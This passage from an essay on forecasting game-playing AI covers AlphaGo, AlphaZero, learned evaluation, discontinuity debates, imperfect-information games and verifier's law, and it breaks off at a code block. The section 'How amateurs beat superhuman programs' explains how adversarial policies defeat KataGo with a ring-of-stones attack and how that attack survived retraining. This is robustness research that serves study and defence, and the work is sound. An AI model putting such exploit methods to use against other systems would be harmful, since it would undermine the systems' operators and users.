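Crazy Stone, the strongest of the older programs, scored 1,929 in the same tournament. Adding the policy network to playouts alone raised AlphaGo's score by 959 points, while adding the value network raised it by 620. Playouts already gave the program a way to judge positions, so the 620 points measure only the gain from adding a second way. The smaller gain therefore doesn't show that the number of moves was a bigger obstacle than judging positions. The value network was also an early model, and DeepMind's next program discarded playouts and became far stronger.

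More hardware made AlphaGo stronger, but the gains shrank. On a single machine, increasing the number of search threads from one to forty raised its rating from 2,203 to 2,890. Moving from 8 GPUs to 176, with 1,202 processors, raised it to 3,140. That is a gain of 250 points over about four and a half doublings, or some 55 points per doubling. Older programs had gained about 100 points per doubling in the middle of their range. A still larger version with 280 GPUs gained only another 28 points.

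The 176-GPU version of AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none in October 2015. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol four games to one.

### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from random play. It used no human games, no playouts and no ladder routine. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, merged the two networks into one with two outputs, a probability for each move and an estimate of the winner, and trained it in a loop:

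1. The program plays a game against itself and runs a search of 1,600 simulations before each move, guided by the current network.
2. For every position, it records the share of simulations that went to each move, and who eventually won.
3. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards those shares and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result.
4. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games.

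In symbols, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v is the network's estimate of it, π is the share of the search that each move received, and p is the network's probability for that move. The last term keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing too large.

The loop works because a search guided by the network usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. Training then teaches the network some of these moves, so the next search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves.

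After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0, using four of Google's custom AI chips (TPUs) against 48. Silver and colleagues also trained the same type of network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, which human beginners read by eye, surprisingly late in its training.

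A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, gives the clearest measurement of judgement separate from search. The network alone, playing whichever move it rated most probable, reached 3,055 Elo. With search, it reached 5,185.

The first number is close to the 3,144 scored in the same tournament by the machine that beat Fan Hui with 176 GPUs. After two years of better training, a network could nearly match that machine by evaluating each position once, without search. But the better network did not make search redundant in Go, because adding search raised the rating by another 2,130 points, about the gap between a beginner and the best human on the chess scale. Ratings from games among related programs probably exaggerate such gaps, but even half of this one would be very large.

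### Back to chess

Two months later DeepMind applied almost the same method to chess, where brute-force search had already succeeded. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting program, AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained separately for chess, shogi and Go. The settings were the same for all three games, except for one that depended on the usual number of legal moves. The researchers expected the network to suit chess and shogi less well than Go, because chess and shogi pieces move differently from one another and can act across the whole board.

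AlphaZero then played 100 games each of chess, shogi and Go. It faced the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi. In Go, it faced the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, not the stronger one trained for 40. ChessBase's *The future is here AlphaZero learns chess* reports the 100-game total for chess.

| Game | Won | Drawn | Lost | Positions a second, AlphaZero | Positions a second, opponent |
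|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 28 | 72 | 0 | 80,000 | 70 million |
| Shogi | 90 | 2 | 8 | 40,000 | 35 million |
| Go | 60 | – | 40 | – | – |

Given a minute per chess move, AlphaZero examined about 4.8 million positions and Stockfish about 4.2 billion. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told VentureBeat that a human grandmaster probably looks at around 100. On a logarithmic scale, AlphaZero's count is roughly midway between the grandmaster's and that of Stockfish's brute-force search, though slightly nearer to Stockfish's. These counts are a poor guide to the total computation, since each of AlphaZero's evaluations takes far more arithmetic than one of Stockfish's.

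In that match, Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed minute for every move. In the 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in December 2018, it had 32 gigabytes, a database of solved endgames and three hours a side, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. That score implies a lead of about 50 Elo points, which is half the lead implied by the first match and less than Fritz gained from one extra ply at a depth of 12. Frequent draws compress ratings at this level, but even allowing for that, learned judgement gave chess a modest improvement on a method that already worked very well.

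### Paying for the search in advance

Stockfish's programmers soon adopted learned evaluation too, but kept their fast alpha-beta search, which needs a fast evaluation function but not a handwritten one. In 2020 they added a small neural network called an efficiently updatable network, a type devised by shogi programmers. A chess move changes only one or two pieces, so the program can adjust the first layer's previous result for those pieces instead of recomputing it from the whole board. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor to run inside a search of millions of positions a second.

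Other researchers removed the search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a network with 270 million adjustable numbers that plays chess by scoring each legal move and choosing the best. In fast games against humans on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, although Lichess ratings are not interchangeable with official ones. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that changing how such a network learns its scores was enough for it to match AlphaZero on a set of chess puzzles when AlphaZero used 400 simulations a move.

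These networks, however, learned from Stockfish. The training data held 15 billion scores for individual moves, which would take one copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce. The researchers had moved the search from the game to the training, so they could do it once and use the result in every later game. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) distinguishes this kind of copying from its own attempt to build the strongest possible player. Self-play can also produce a player that doesn't search during games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a network from the Leela Chess Zero project that plays at grandmaster level with its policy output alone. But its training also relied on search, because a tree search chose the moves in the games it learned from.

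So a system that seems to play by intuition may owe its skill to an enormous amount of search during training. This matters for forecasting because the search needs a way to check results only during training. After that, using the skill can take little compute.

### Was 2016 a jump?

How large AlphaGo's jump was depends on how fast Go programs were already improving. Until about 2012, they had been gaining about one dan a year, and DeepMind equates an amateur dan with about 230 Elo points. The table below divides AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone by that rate to convert it into years of progress. The last column assumes half the rate because progress later slowed.

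| Version | Elo | Lead in years, at one dan a year | Lead in years, at half a dan a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with one GPU | 2,181 | 1 | 2 |
| AlphaGo with 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 4 | 8 |
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,140 | 5 | 11 |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 | 8 | 16 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 5,185 | 14 | 28 |

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* counts progress as a moderate discontinuity if it arrives at least ten years early. By the faster trend, neither of the famous matches qualifies, but AlphaGo Zero does, even after subtracting the two years that had passed. By the slower trend, the program that beat Fan Hui already qualifies. The columns differ only in what they assume Go programmers would have achieved without AlphaGo.

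The first row is the best evidence for Brundage's argument that hardware and team size explain much of the surprise. Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors, and AlphaGo with 48 processors and a single GPU was only about one dan stronger. Brundage noted that hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from around 2,200 to well over 3,000, which took it from amateur to professional strength.

But Crazy Stone could not have used that hardware in the same way. Running on 1,202 processors might have added about 500 points to its rating, which would still have left it about 700 points, or three dan, behind the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Hardware therefore accounts for up to about 40% of that lead. Most of the rest came from better methods, including those that let AlphaGo benefit from GPUs at all.

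Team size may well explain why the jump happened in 2015 and not in 2020, but it doesn't make the jump smaller. Someone who had extrapolated from the results of one- and two-person projects would still have been wrong unless they had also predicted that a large company would take an interest.

srconstantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, went further than Brundage and argued that deep learning had not clearly beaten the trend in strategy games at all. Exponential growth in hardware had bought roughly linear growth in Elo, in Go as in chess. The chess evidence at the time was Giraffe, a program with a learned evaluation function, which was about as strong as the programs of the late 1990s. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish eleven months later. Still, srconstantin was more nearly right about chess than about Go. The Swedish ratings show no large jump in chess through 2018, and AlphaZero's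 lead over Stockfish was small. The same algorithm produced a leap in one game and a step in the other, mainly because brute force had left so much less room for improvement in chess.

According to one reply published on Astral Codex Ten, anyone can find, after the event, some measure or period in which a straight line fits. That is a fair complaint, and it applies equally to lines chosen to make AlphaGo look abrupt. The remedy is to use measures that people were already watching. In 2014 these were ranks on KGS and handicaps against professionals, and on those measures AlphaGo made at least five years of ordinary progress in about one.

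Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the question of whether Go strength also jumped inside DeepMind. The published record suggests fast but continuous improvement. AlphaGo gained about 600 points in the five months between its two matches, and AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly throughout training. An engineer watching that curve would have seen no sudden jump, but the public saw only three results in two years.

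Go programs also went very quickly from beating a top professional to being clearly superhuman. In January 2017, ten months after the match with Lee, a version called AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against the strongest professionals. In chess, nine years separated Deep Blue's win over Kasparov from the first program with a clearly superhuman rating. Go players therefore had much less time to adjust than chess players did.

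### One recipe, three players

AlphaZero is a general method that produces specialised systems. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and what the chess network had learned did not reduce the training needed for the next one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The gain spread to other games because people could run the method again, which took hours or days on thousands of chips.

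The recipe also has strict requirements. The search must compute exactly which position follows from each move, and training requires a definite record of who won. The rules of a board game provide both with very little computation, so AlphaGo Zero could play about 19 games a second for three days. A professional playing three games a day would need about ninety fifty-year careers to play as many.

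Quanta Magazine (2018) reported that DeepMind hoped to apply similar methods to problems such as room-temperature superconductors and protein folding. Hassabis said in an interview reproduced in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality* that board games are "quite easy in some ways" because the step from one state to the next is so well specified, while the real world is "much more tricky to figure out". Superconductor research has no set of rules that can give the result of an experiment in a microsecond, and the loop cannot run without one.

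### How amateurs beat superhuman programs

Even in Go, self-play left a weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. The most effective attack gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a huge number of stones.

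The attack isn't good Go by ordinary standards, and human players can anticipate it. One of the paper's authors, a strong amateur, learned to carry it out without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

More search did not solve the problem, since the attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo searched 10 million positions a move, thousands of times more than AlphaGo Zero used in training. If the network rates a group as almost certainly alive, the search explores few of the lines in which it dies. Go programs before 2006 also failed at judging whether groups were alive, and the weakness remained in positions that self-play rarely produced. Both players in self-play were copies of the same program, and because neither recognised the danger, they rarely built such rings or attacked them.

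KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results by training the attacker further. A new version of the ring attack won 65% of its games against the December 2023 KataGo. The developer added positions from that attack, but a version with a larger, more oblong ring beat the May 2024 KataGo, winning 56% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. These win rates were lower than the original attack's, so the training had helped. But each repair covered rings that KataGo had already lost to, and the attackers could find a different one.

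## Backgammon, Arimaa, poker and Stratego as tests of what makes a game hard

Go combines hundreds of legal moves per turn, long games and positions that are hard to score, so we cannot tell from Go alone which of these obstacles stopped brute-force search. Other games mix them differently, and some add hidden information. The dates when programs reached top human level in those games give some idea of which obstacles mattered most.

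### Backgammon: hundreds of options and almost no search

Backgammon is a race in which two players roll dice, move their pieces around a track in opposite directions and send back any lone enemy piece they land on. A game usually takes 50 to 60 plies. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, counts 21 possible dice rolls per ply and about 20 legal moves for each roll, for a branching factor of about 420, which is higher than Go's. Dice also make pruning harder, because a program has to average over the rolls and cannot skip the remaining ones after one bad result. Without pruning, a search of 36 billion positions per move, as Deep Blue did in chess, would have covered only four plies of backgammon.

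Programmers also struggled to write down how experts judge a position. The best early program was BKG, by Hans Berliner, the critic of chess programs. In 1979 it beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, by seven points to one. Berliner analysed the games and concluded that Villa had played better. BKG had missed the best play in 8 of the 73 positions where it had a real choice, but lucky dice rolls had made up for its mistakes.

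Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained neural networks to do the judging. His first program, Neurogammon, learned from records of expert games and reached a strong intermediate level. His second, TD-Gammon, learned by playing itself, using temporal-difference learning. This method adjusts each estimate of who will win towards the estimate made one ply later, on the grounds that the later one is closer to the end of the game and usually better. The rule for changing the network's adjustable numbers, w, is

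change in w = α (Y<sub>t+1</sub> − Y<sub>t</sub>) × Σ λ<sup>t−k</sup> ∇Y<sub>k</sub>

where Y<sub>t</sub> is the estimate at ply t, α is a small step size, and ∇Y<sub>k</sub> is the direction in which to change w to raise the estimate at ply k. The sum runs over all plies up to t, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning and, one ply later, 70%. Training nudges the 60% upwards. If λ is 0.7, the estimate one ply earlier gets 70% of that nudge, and the one before it gets 49%. At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of the next estimate, so over many games information about real wins works its way back to the opening.

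A network given only the raw board matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, the program became far stronger than any before it. In 1991 it lost by 13 points over 51 games against three strong players. A later version, which searched only two plies, lost by a single point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Experts began to copy its opening moves. Kit Woolsey, then one of the world's top players, thought its positional judgement was far better than his own. He noted that, in contrast to a chess computer, it was best in vague positions and weakest where a person could calculate.

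Dice made search impractical in backgammon, but they also made learning easier. They pushed the program into varied positions, whereas a program that plays itself at a game without chance may see only a narrow range and develop a strategy that works only there. Tesauro described this weakness in 1995, and attackers later exploited one of the same kind in KataGo. Dice also helped bring games to an end, so even two random players, who could take thousands of plies to finish, produced a result to learn from. And because luck affects the outcome, a small change in a position usually makes a small change in the chance of winning, which is easier for a network to learn than the sharp wins and losses of chess.

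Backgammon was also easier to learn because simple rules that give each feature a fixed value, such as a penalty for leaving a piece exposed, already play better than a typical human beginner. The network learned these rules before anything subtler. Tesauro guessed that such rules would do much worse in chess and Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it. Researchers were already trying temporal-difference learning on Go by 1995, and this dependence may be why learned evaluation took another twenty years to beat a professional.

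### Arimaa: 17,000 options and a hand-written evaluation

Omar Syed invented Arimaa in 2002, after Deep Blue's victory, to be hard for computers. Players use a chess set and take up to four steps per turn, each moving one piece one square. Stronger pieces can push, pull and freeze weaker ones. Players usually win by getting one of their eight rabbits, the weakest pieces, to the far side of the board. Syed offered $10,000 for a program that could beat the top human player before 2020.

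The four steps in an Arimaa turn combine into about 17,000 different moves. Positions are also hard to score, because captures are rarer than in chess and progress often depends on slow manoeuvring. According to *Building a World-Champion Arimaa Program*, a program would have to look at least five turns ahead to compete with strong players, which is too deep for a simple alpha-beta search. A program that searched as many positions as Deep Blue would only just have reached five turns, even with ideal pruning.

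In 2015 the program Sharp won the prize, taking seven of nine games against three human defenders. It ran alpha-beta search on ordinary desktop hardware. David Wu, who wrote Sharp and later developed KataGo, explains in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* how he made this search work with a branching factor of 17,000.

At the start of each search, Sharp ranks every legal move using a statistical model of expert play. The model gives each feature of a move, such as capturing a horse, a strength learned from several thousand expert games. It multiplies the strengths of a move's features, then divides the product by the sum of the products for all legal moves to get the move's probability. If the only three legal moves had products of 6, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 60%, 30% and 10%. In games not used in training, the model ranked the expert's move in the top 1% of legal moves 81%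 of the time, and in the top 20% more than 99% of the time. Sharp could therefore search lower-ranked moves less deeply at little risk.

Ranking all the moves took a tenth of a second, which was too slow to repeat inside the search tree, so Sharp used hand-written routines there to propose the roughly 3% of legal moves likely to matter tactically. By Sharp's own scoring, choosing only from these moves lost an average of 6% of a rabbit's value per move compared with the expert's choice. The evaluation function was also written by hand and was thousands of lines long. Other programmers had tried Monte Carlo tree search without much success.

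Arimaa has nearly seventy times as many options per turn as Go, yet Sharp beat its human opponents a few months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. Sharp used a refined version of the method that had failed at Go. A large number of options hinders search less when most of them are easy to recognise as useless, and it also hampers the human opponent. The date of Sharp's win is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because people had played Arimaa for only thirteen years, and its best players were probably further from perfect play than those of chess or Go. Wu also thought Sharp had been somewhat lucky in the match.

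The result was also sudden. Humans had beaten the top program convincingly every year through 2014. In the year before the 2015 competition, Sharp gained 400 Elo points, measured in fast games against its older versions. Wu had been improving it for years, but the public contest took place only once a year.

Shogi lies between chess and Go. Players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Clarke, who wrote a shogi program, found that this can push the number of legal moves to 200 or more. But Tord Romstad, a chess programmer discussing the game with him, doubted that this was the main problem. He argued in *Re: Semi-OT Go programming* (2005) that shogi was harder than chess because material matters less than the initiative and king safety, which are difficult to measure. Romstad had also written a program for hexagonal chess, where positions with more than 100 legal moves are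 common. It used mostly the same code as his ordinary chess program and seemed about as strong. This was one programmer's impression, but it is a rare case where the number of moves grew while the way to judge positions stayed much the same.

Shogi programs beat a retired 68-year-old champion in 2012 and were outperforming the best active players by 2017. AlphaZero appeared that same year, and Silver and colleagues report that it passed the leading shogi program after less than 24 hours of training.

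### Why hidden information breaks ordinary search

In all these games both players can see the whole position. A small card game shows what changes when they can't. Ann and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and Bob does not see it. If she checks, she shows the card, winning Bob's chip if it is high and losing her own if it is low. If she bets a second chip, Bob can fold and lose one chip, or call and win or lose two. Ann should always bet a high card, but she has to decide how often to bluff with a low one.

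Suppose Ann has bet. If she never bluffs, calling costs Bob two chips and folding costs one, so he should fold. If she always bluffs, calling breaks even on average, so he should call. Bob sees the same thing in both cases. The value of his position depends on Ann's strategy, including what she would have done with a card she does not hold, so an evaluation function whose only input is the state of the table cannot calculate it.

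If a minimax program searches the low-card case separately from the high-card case, Bob's best reply to a bet is to call, so the program never bluffs. But if Ann never bluffs, Bob can fold every time, and she breaks even. She does better by bluffing with one low card in three. Then three bets in four come from high cards, and Bob loses an average of one chip whether he calls or folds. If Bob calls two-thirds of the time, Ann likewise gains nothing by changing how often she bluffs. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and it earns Ann an average of a third of a chip per game.

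Hidden information matters much less when players' choices reveal little and bluffing has little value. Scrabble players cannot see each other's letters and have about 700 legal moves per turn, yet the program Maven was beating top players by 1998. It sampled sets of letters the opponent might hold and simulated the next few turns after each candidate move.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation and poker

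Poker programs found good bluffing frequencies with counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The program plays both sides. At each decision it calculates the regret for each action, which is how much more that action would have earned than the current strategy did. It weights the regret by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to this decision, leaving out the player's own earlier choices, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual". The program adds up these regrets over many rounds, and in each new round it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their total regret, giving no weight to those with negative totals.

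Here are the first four rounds for Ann's low card and for Bob facing a bet, starting from coin flips:

| Round | Ann bluffs | Bob calls | Total regret afterwards: bluff / check | Total regret afterwards: call / fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | +0.125 / −0.125 | +0.125 / −0.125 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | +0.125 / +0.375 | +0.125 / −1.125 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | −0.25 / +0.5 | +0.125 / −1.0 |
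| 4 | 0% | 100% | −0.75 / +0.5 | +0.125 / −0.5 |

In round 1 a bluff earns Ann −0.5 on average, compared with −1 for checking and −0.75 for her half-and-half strategy. Her regret for bluffing is therefore 0.25, halved to 0.125 because she draws a low card half the time. She then bluffs every time and Bob calls every time, so her regret for checking rises. After round 4 Bob's regret for folding is rising, and in a few more rounds he will begin to fold. The players keep adjusting to each other in this way, but their average strategies over all the rounds approach the equilibrium, in which Ann bluffs a third of the time and Bob calls two-thirds of the time.

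Real poker is far too large for this to work directly. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards and can bet almost any amount, and the game tree has about 10^164 nodes. For years programs solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands and bets, and human experts exploited the differences between that game and the real one.

Two programs overcame this in 2017 by solving the current situation again, in more detail, during play. DeepStack, from a group led by Michael Bowling at the University of Alberta, added a neural network that estimates values partway down the tree. The network's input includes the probability of every hand each player might hold, and its output is a value for each hand, so its estimates depend on those probabilities as well as the cards on the table. DeepStack beat a group of professionals over about 45,000 hands. Libratus, by Noam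 Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four specialists in the two-player game over 120,000 hands.

Both depended on hold'em having little hidden information. A player can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards, so a program can keep a probability for each one.

### Stratego

Stratego is a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. A player usually has only about 20 legal moves per turn, fewer than in chess, but games often last hundreds of moves. There are more than 10^33 ways to arrange one side's pieces, too many for any program to keep a probability for each.

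*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program that learned from self-play and used no search. In ordinary self-play, strategies can keep cycling without settling, as Ann's and Bob's did. To prevent this, DeepMind penalised the program for moving away from a reference strategy, which makes the training settle. The strategy it settles on becomes the next reference, and in theory repeating this leads to an equilibrium. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site, and finished third in its rankings.

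Three years later a mostly academic team brought search back. Their program, Ataraxos, which Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, has one network that proposes moves and predicts results, and a second, the belief network, that learns from self-play to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move it:

1. samples possible arrangements from the belief network;
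2. plays each candidate move forward up to 40 plies in those arrangements, using the first network for both sides;
3. averages the predicted results for each candidate;
4. shifts its move probabilities towards the better candidates and picks at random from the result.

The program never has to list every arrangement, and step 4 keeps its play from becoming predictable. It takes just over a second per move.

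Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the program, which did not adapt to him. Ataraxos's main training run used about a five-hundredth of DeepNash's computing cost and a thirtieth of its games. Programs built with the same techniques beat top players at a smaller version of Stratego and set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, so this too was a general method that produced specialised systems. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reports that the work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026.

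Search may not be essential to strong play. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online strategy game that hides most of the map. It trained for seven days on four GPUs, using plain self-play with a reward only for winning, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Two of the three researchers had worked on DeepStack, which needed much more specialised methods to play poker, a game with far less hidden information.

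### Which feature orders the dates

The table lists the games by the date when a program first reached top human level. It also includes checkers, in which the program Chinook took the world title in 1994 after the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness. Lengths are approximate.

| Game | Options per turn | Length in plies | Scoring a position | Hidden information | Top human level | Method |
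|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 420, with dice | 55 | Hard to write, easy to learn | None | 1992–95 | Learned evaluation, two-ply search |
| Checkers | 3 | 70 | Easy | None | 1994 | Alpha-beta, endgame database |
| Chess | 35 | 80 | Easy | None | 1997 | Alpha-beta on custom chips |
| Scrabble | 700 | 25 | Easy | Letters, little bluffing | 1998 | Sampled continuations |
| Arimaa | 17,000 | 90 | Hard | None | 2015 | Alpha-beta, learned move ranking |
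| Go | 250 | 200–350 | Very hard | None | 2016 | Learned networks, tree search |
| Shogi | 90–200 | 115 | Fairly hard | None | By 2017 | Alpha-beta |
| Poker (two-player, no-limit) | Up to thousands of bet sizes | A few per hand | Depends on beliefs | 1,326 hands | 2017 | Regret minimisation, re-solving during play |
| Stratego | 20 | Hundreds | Depends on beliefs | 10^33 arrangements | 2025 | Self-play, belief network, search |

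The number of options per turn barely predicts the order of these dates. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, and here it is about 0.1. Stratego has fewer options per turn than any other game in the table except checkers, yet it fell last. Game length is a better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.5, or 0.8 without poker. The size of the whole game tree, which is determined by options and length together, has a correlation of about 0.7.

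Grouping the games by how easily a program can score a position most cleanly matches the order in which they fell to programs. The four games where scoring was easy, or became easy with learning, all fell by 1998. The three where it was hard fell between 2015 and 2017, and the two where the score depends on players' beliefs fell in 2017 and 2025. Randomly sorting the nine games into groups of four, three and two would match the dates this well about once in 600 tries.

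That figure would be impressive if someone had fixed the groups in advance. Some of the grades have earlier support, such as Romstad's view of shogi in 2005. But in 1990 an informed person would have graded backgammon as hard, because programmers had tried for decades to write down what experts knew and failed. Backgammon moved to the easy group only when Tesauro found that a network could learn it. The feature that best matches the order of the dates is therefore the hardest to assess beforehand, and a game's grade changes with the methods available. Length is a worse guide, but anyone can measure it in advance.

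The nine dates are also not independent evidence. All but Stratego's fall into two clusters, one in the 1990s and one from 2015 to 2017, and the programs within each cluster had similar hardware. Effort also varied enormously. IBM spent years on Deep Blue, while the main financial reward for solving Arimaa was a $10,000 prize. Stratego may have come last partly because it was neglected, as the opponents DeepNash beat included programs from a 2012 student competition. Cheaper hardware helped Ataraxos, but a better algorithm probably mattered more, because DeepNash had used far more computation and still fallen short.

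Even the programmers closest to a game could misjudge what would work. After Chinook lost its first match to Tinsley, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues argued in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (1993) that extra search was close to its useful limit in checkers, and that this had to change before computers could dominate checkers or chess. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess four years later.

Still, some people predicted well in advance which games programs would master first. Tsan-sheng Hsu (2024), in *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*, reproduces predictions that Victor Allis and colleagues made in 1990 for the year 2000. They expected programs to be better than any human at checkers and Othello, level with the world champion at chess, and still amateurs at full-size Go. They were right about all four, but they also put 9-by-9 Go only one level below chess, and no program beat a world-class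 player at it without a handicap until 2009. They may have been extrapolating from how strong each game's programs already were more than reasoning from the structure of the games. It was harder to predict when programs would master full-size Go. David Levy, who had a good record of predictions about chess, wrote in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* that he had long been telling people to expect a champion-level Go program in about 2035.

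## Proving theorems and judging research

A program can immediately score the result of any game in the last section, even Stratego, so those games cannot show how much a good checker matters. Proving theorems and judging research allow a better comparison, because a computer can check a mathematical proof written in a suitable language, but nobody has a quick way to check whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

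### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei pointed out that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes many attempts to solve but only moments to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He uses "proportional" loosely, without giving units, but he lists five conditions that make training easier. The table applies these conditions to Go, proving theorems, and judging research.

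| Condition | Finished game of Go | Proof in a checkable language | Research proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Yes, once they agree how to state the theorem | Often not |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes | Usually | No, the research may take months |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only as many as experts have time for |
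| Low noise: the verdict closely follows quality | Yes | Yes | No |
| Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions | No, only win or loss | No, only valid or invalid | Experts can rank them, but they disagree |

Wei does not think the last condition is a serious obstacle, because averaging many yes-or-no verdicts produces a graded score.

In reinforcement learning, a checker supplies the reward by grading each attempt at a problem. If checks are fast and run in parallel, a model can learn from millions of attempts.

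A checker also helps after training, by filtering attempts. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 tries. In 5,000 tries it has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and a perfect checker will pick it out. An imperfect checker is much less useful. If p is the share of attempts that are correct, and the checker accepts every correct attempt and a share f of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted attempts that are correct is

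p / (p + f(1 − p))

If 1 in 1,000 attempted proofs is correct and a checker wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones, only 9% of the proofs it accepts are correct. Cutting that error rate to 0.01% raises the figure to 91%. But if the problem gets harder and only 1 in 100,000 attempts is correct, the figure falls back to 9% even with the better checker. Hard problems therefore need a very reliable checker. Wrongly accepted proofs also damage training, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them.

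Some checkers exist only during training. *Rethinking Verifiability* gives the example of competition problems with short numerical answers. A program can mark these instantly if it has the answer key, but otherwise checking an answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. A model trained on problems with keys can still apply what it learned to problems without them, much as the chess networks trained on Stockfish's scores could later play without searching.

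### Is the law circular?

Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks, the standard task sets researchers use to compare systems, are easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. But he also observes that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years meets the first four conditions, and that benchmarks that don't meet them would struggle to become popular. If researchers mostly measure work that is easy to check, most solved benchmarks will be easy to check whether or not the law is true.

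Others have noticed the same gap in the evidence. The newsletter Understanding AI observes that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to check. *TastyBench* finds many benchmarks for the engineering skills used in AI research but few for the other skills it requires. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found that progress had recently sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. AI companies had also deliberately worked on those two fields, so effort may explain part of the difference, although the companies presumably chose them partly because answers there are easy to check.

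The games provide a test that doesn't depend on which benchmarks became popular. All nine had a near-perfect checker from the start, yet programs reached top human level at dates ranging from the early 1990s to 2025. Go had a checker for all 48 years between the first Go program and AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol. So having a checker does not determine when a capability will arrive. In Wei's defence, his argument is about a period in which reinforcement learning works in many domains, and for most of those 48 years it did not.

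Language models learned some skills without a good checker. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists translation among the tasks that are nearly as hard to check as to do, because a careful checker has to translate the passage again. Models still became good translators early, by learning from enormous amounts of human text. The law is more plausible for skills that models can't learn by imitation alone.

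Wei made a testable prediction that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties, though a failure could be excused by calling the problem unsolvable. A better test would compare AI's progress on work that is easy to check with its progress on work that is hard to check, even though that means paying people to grade the harder-to-check work.

### How Lean checks a proof

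Mathematics has far more options at each step than any game. A mathematician can introduce any number, function or intermediate claim, so the branching factor has no limit and brute-force search cannot list all the possible first moves.

What mathematics does have is an excellent checker. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs, and a computer verifies each step. Here is a short Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

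```
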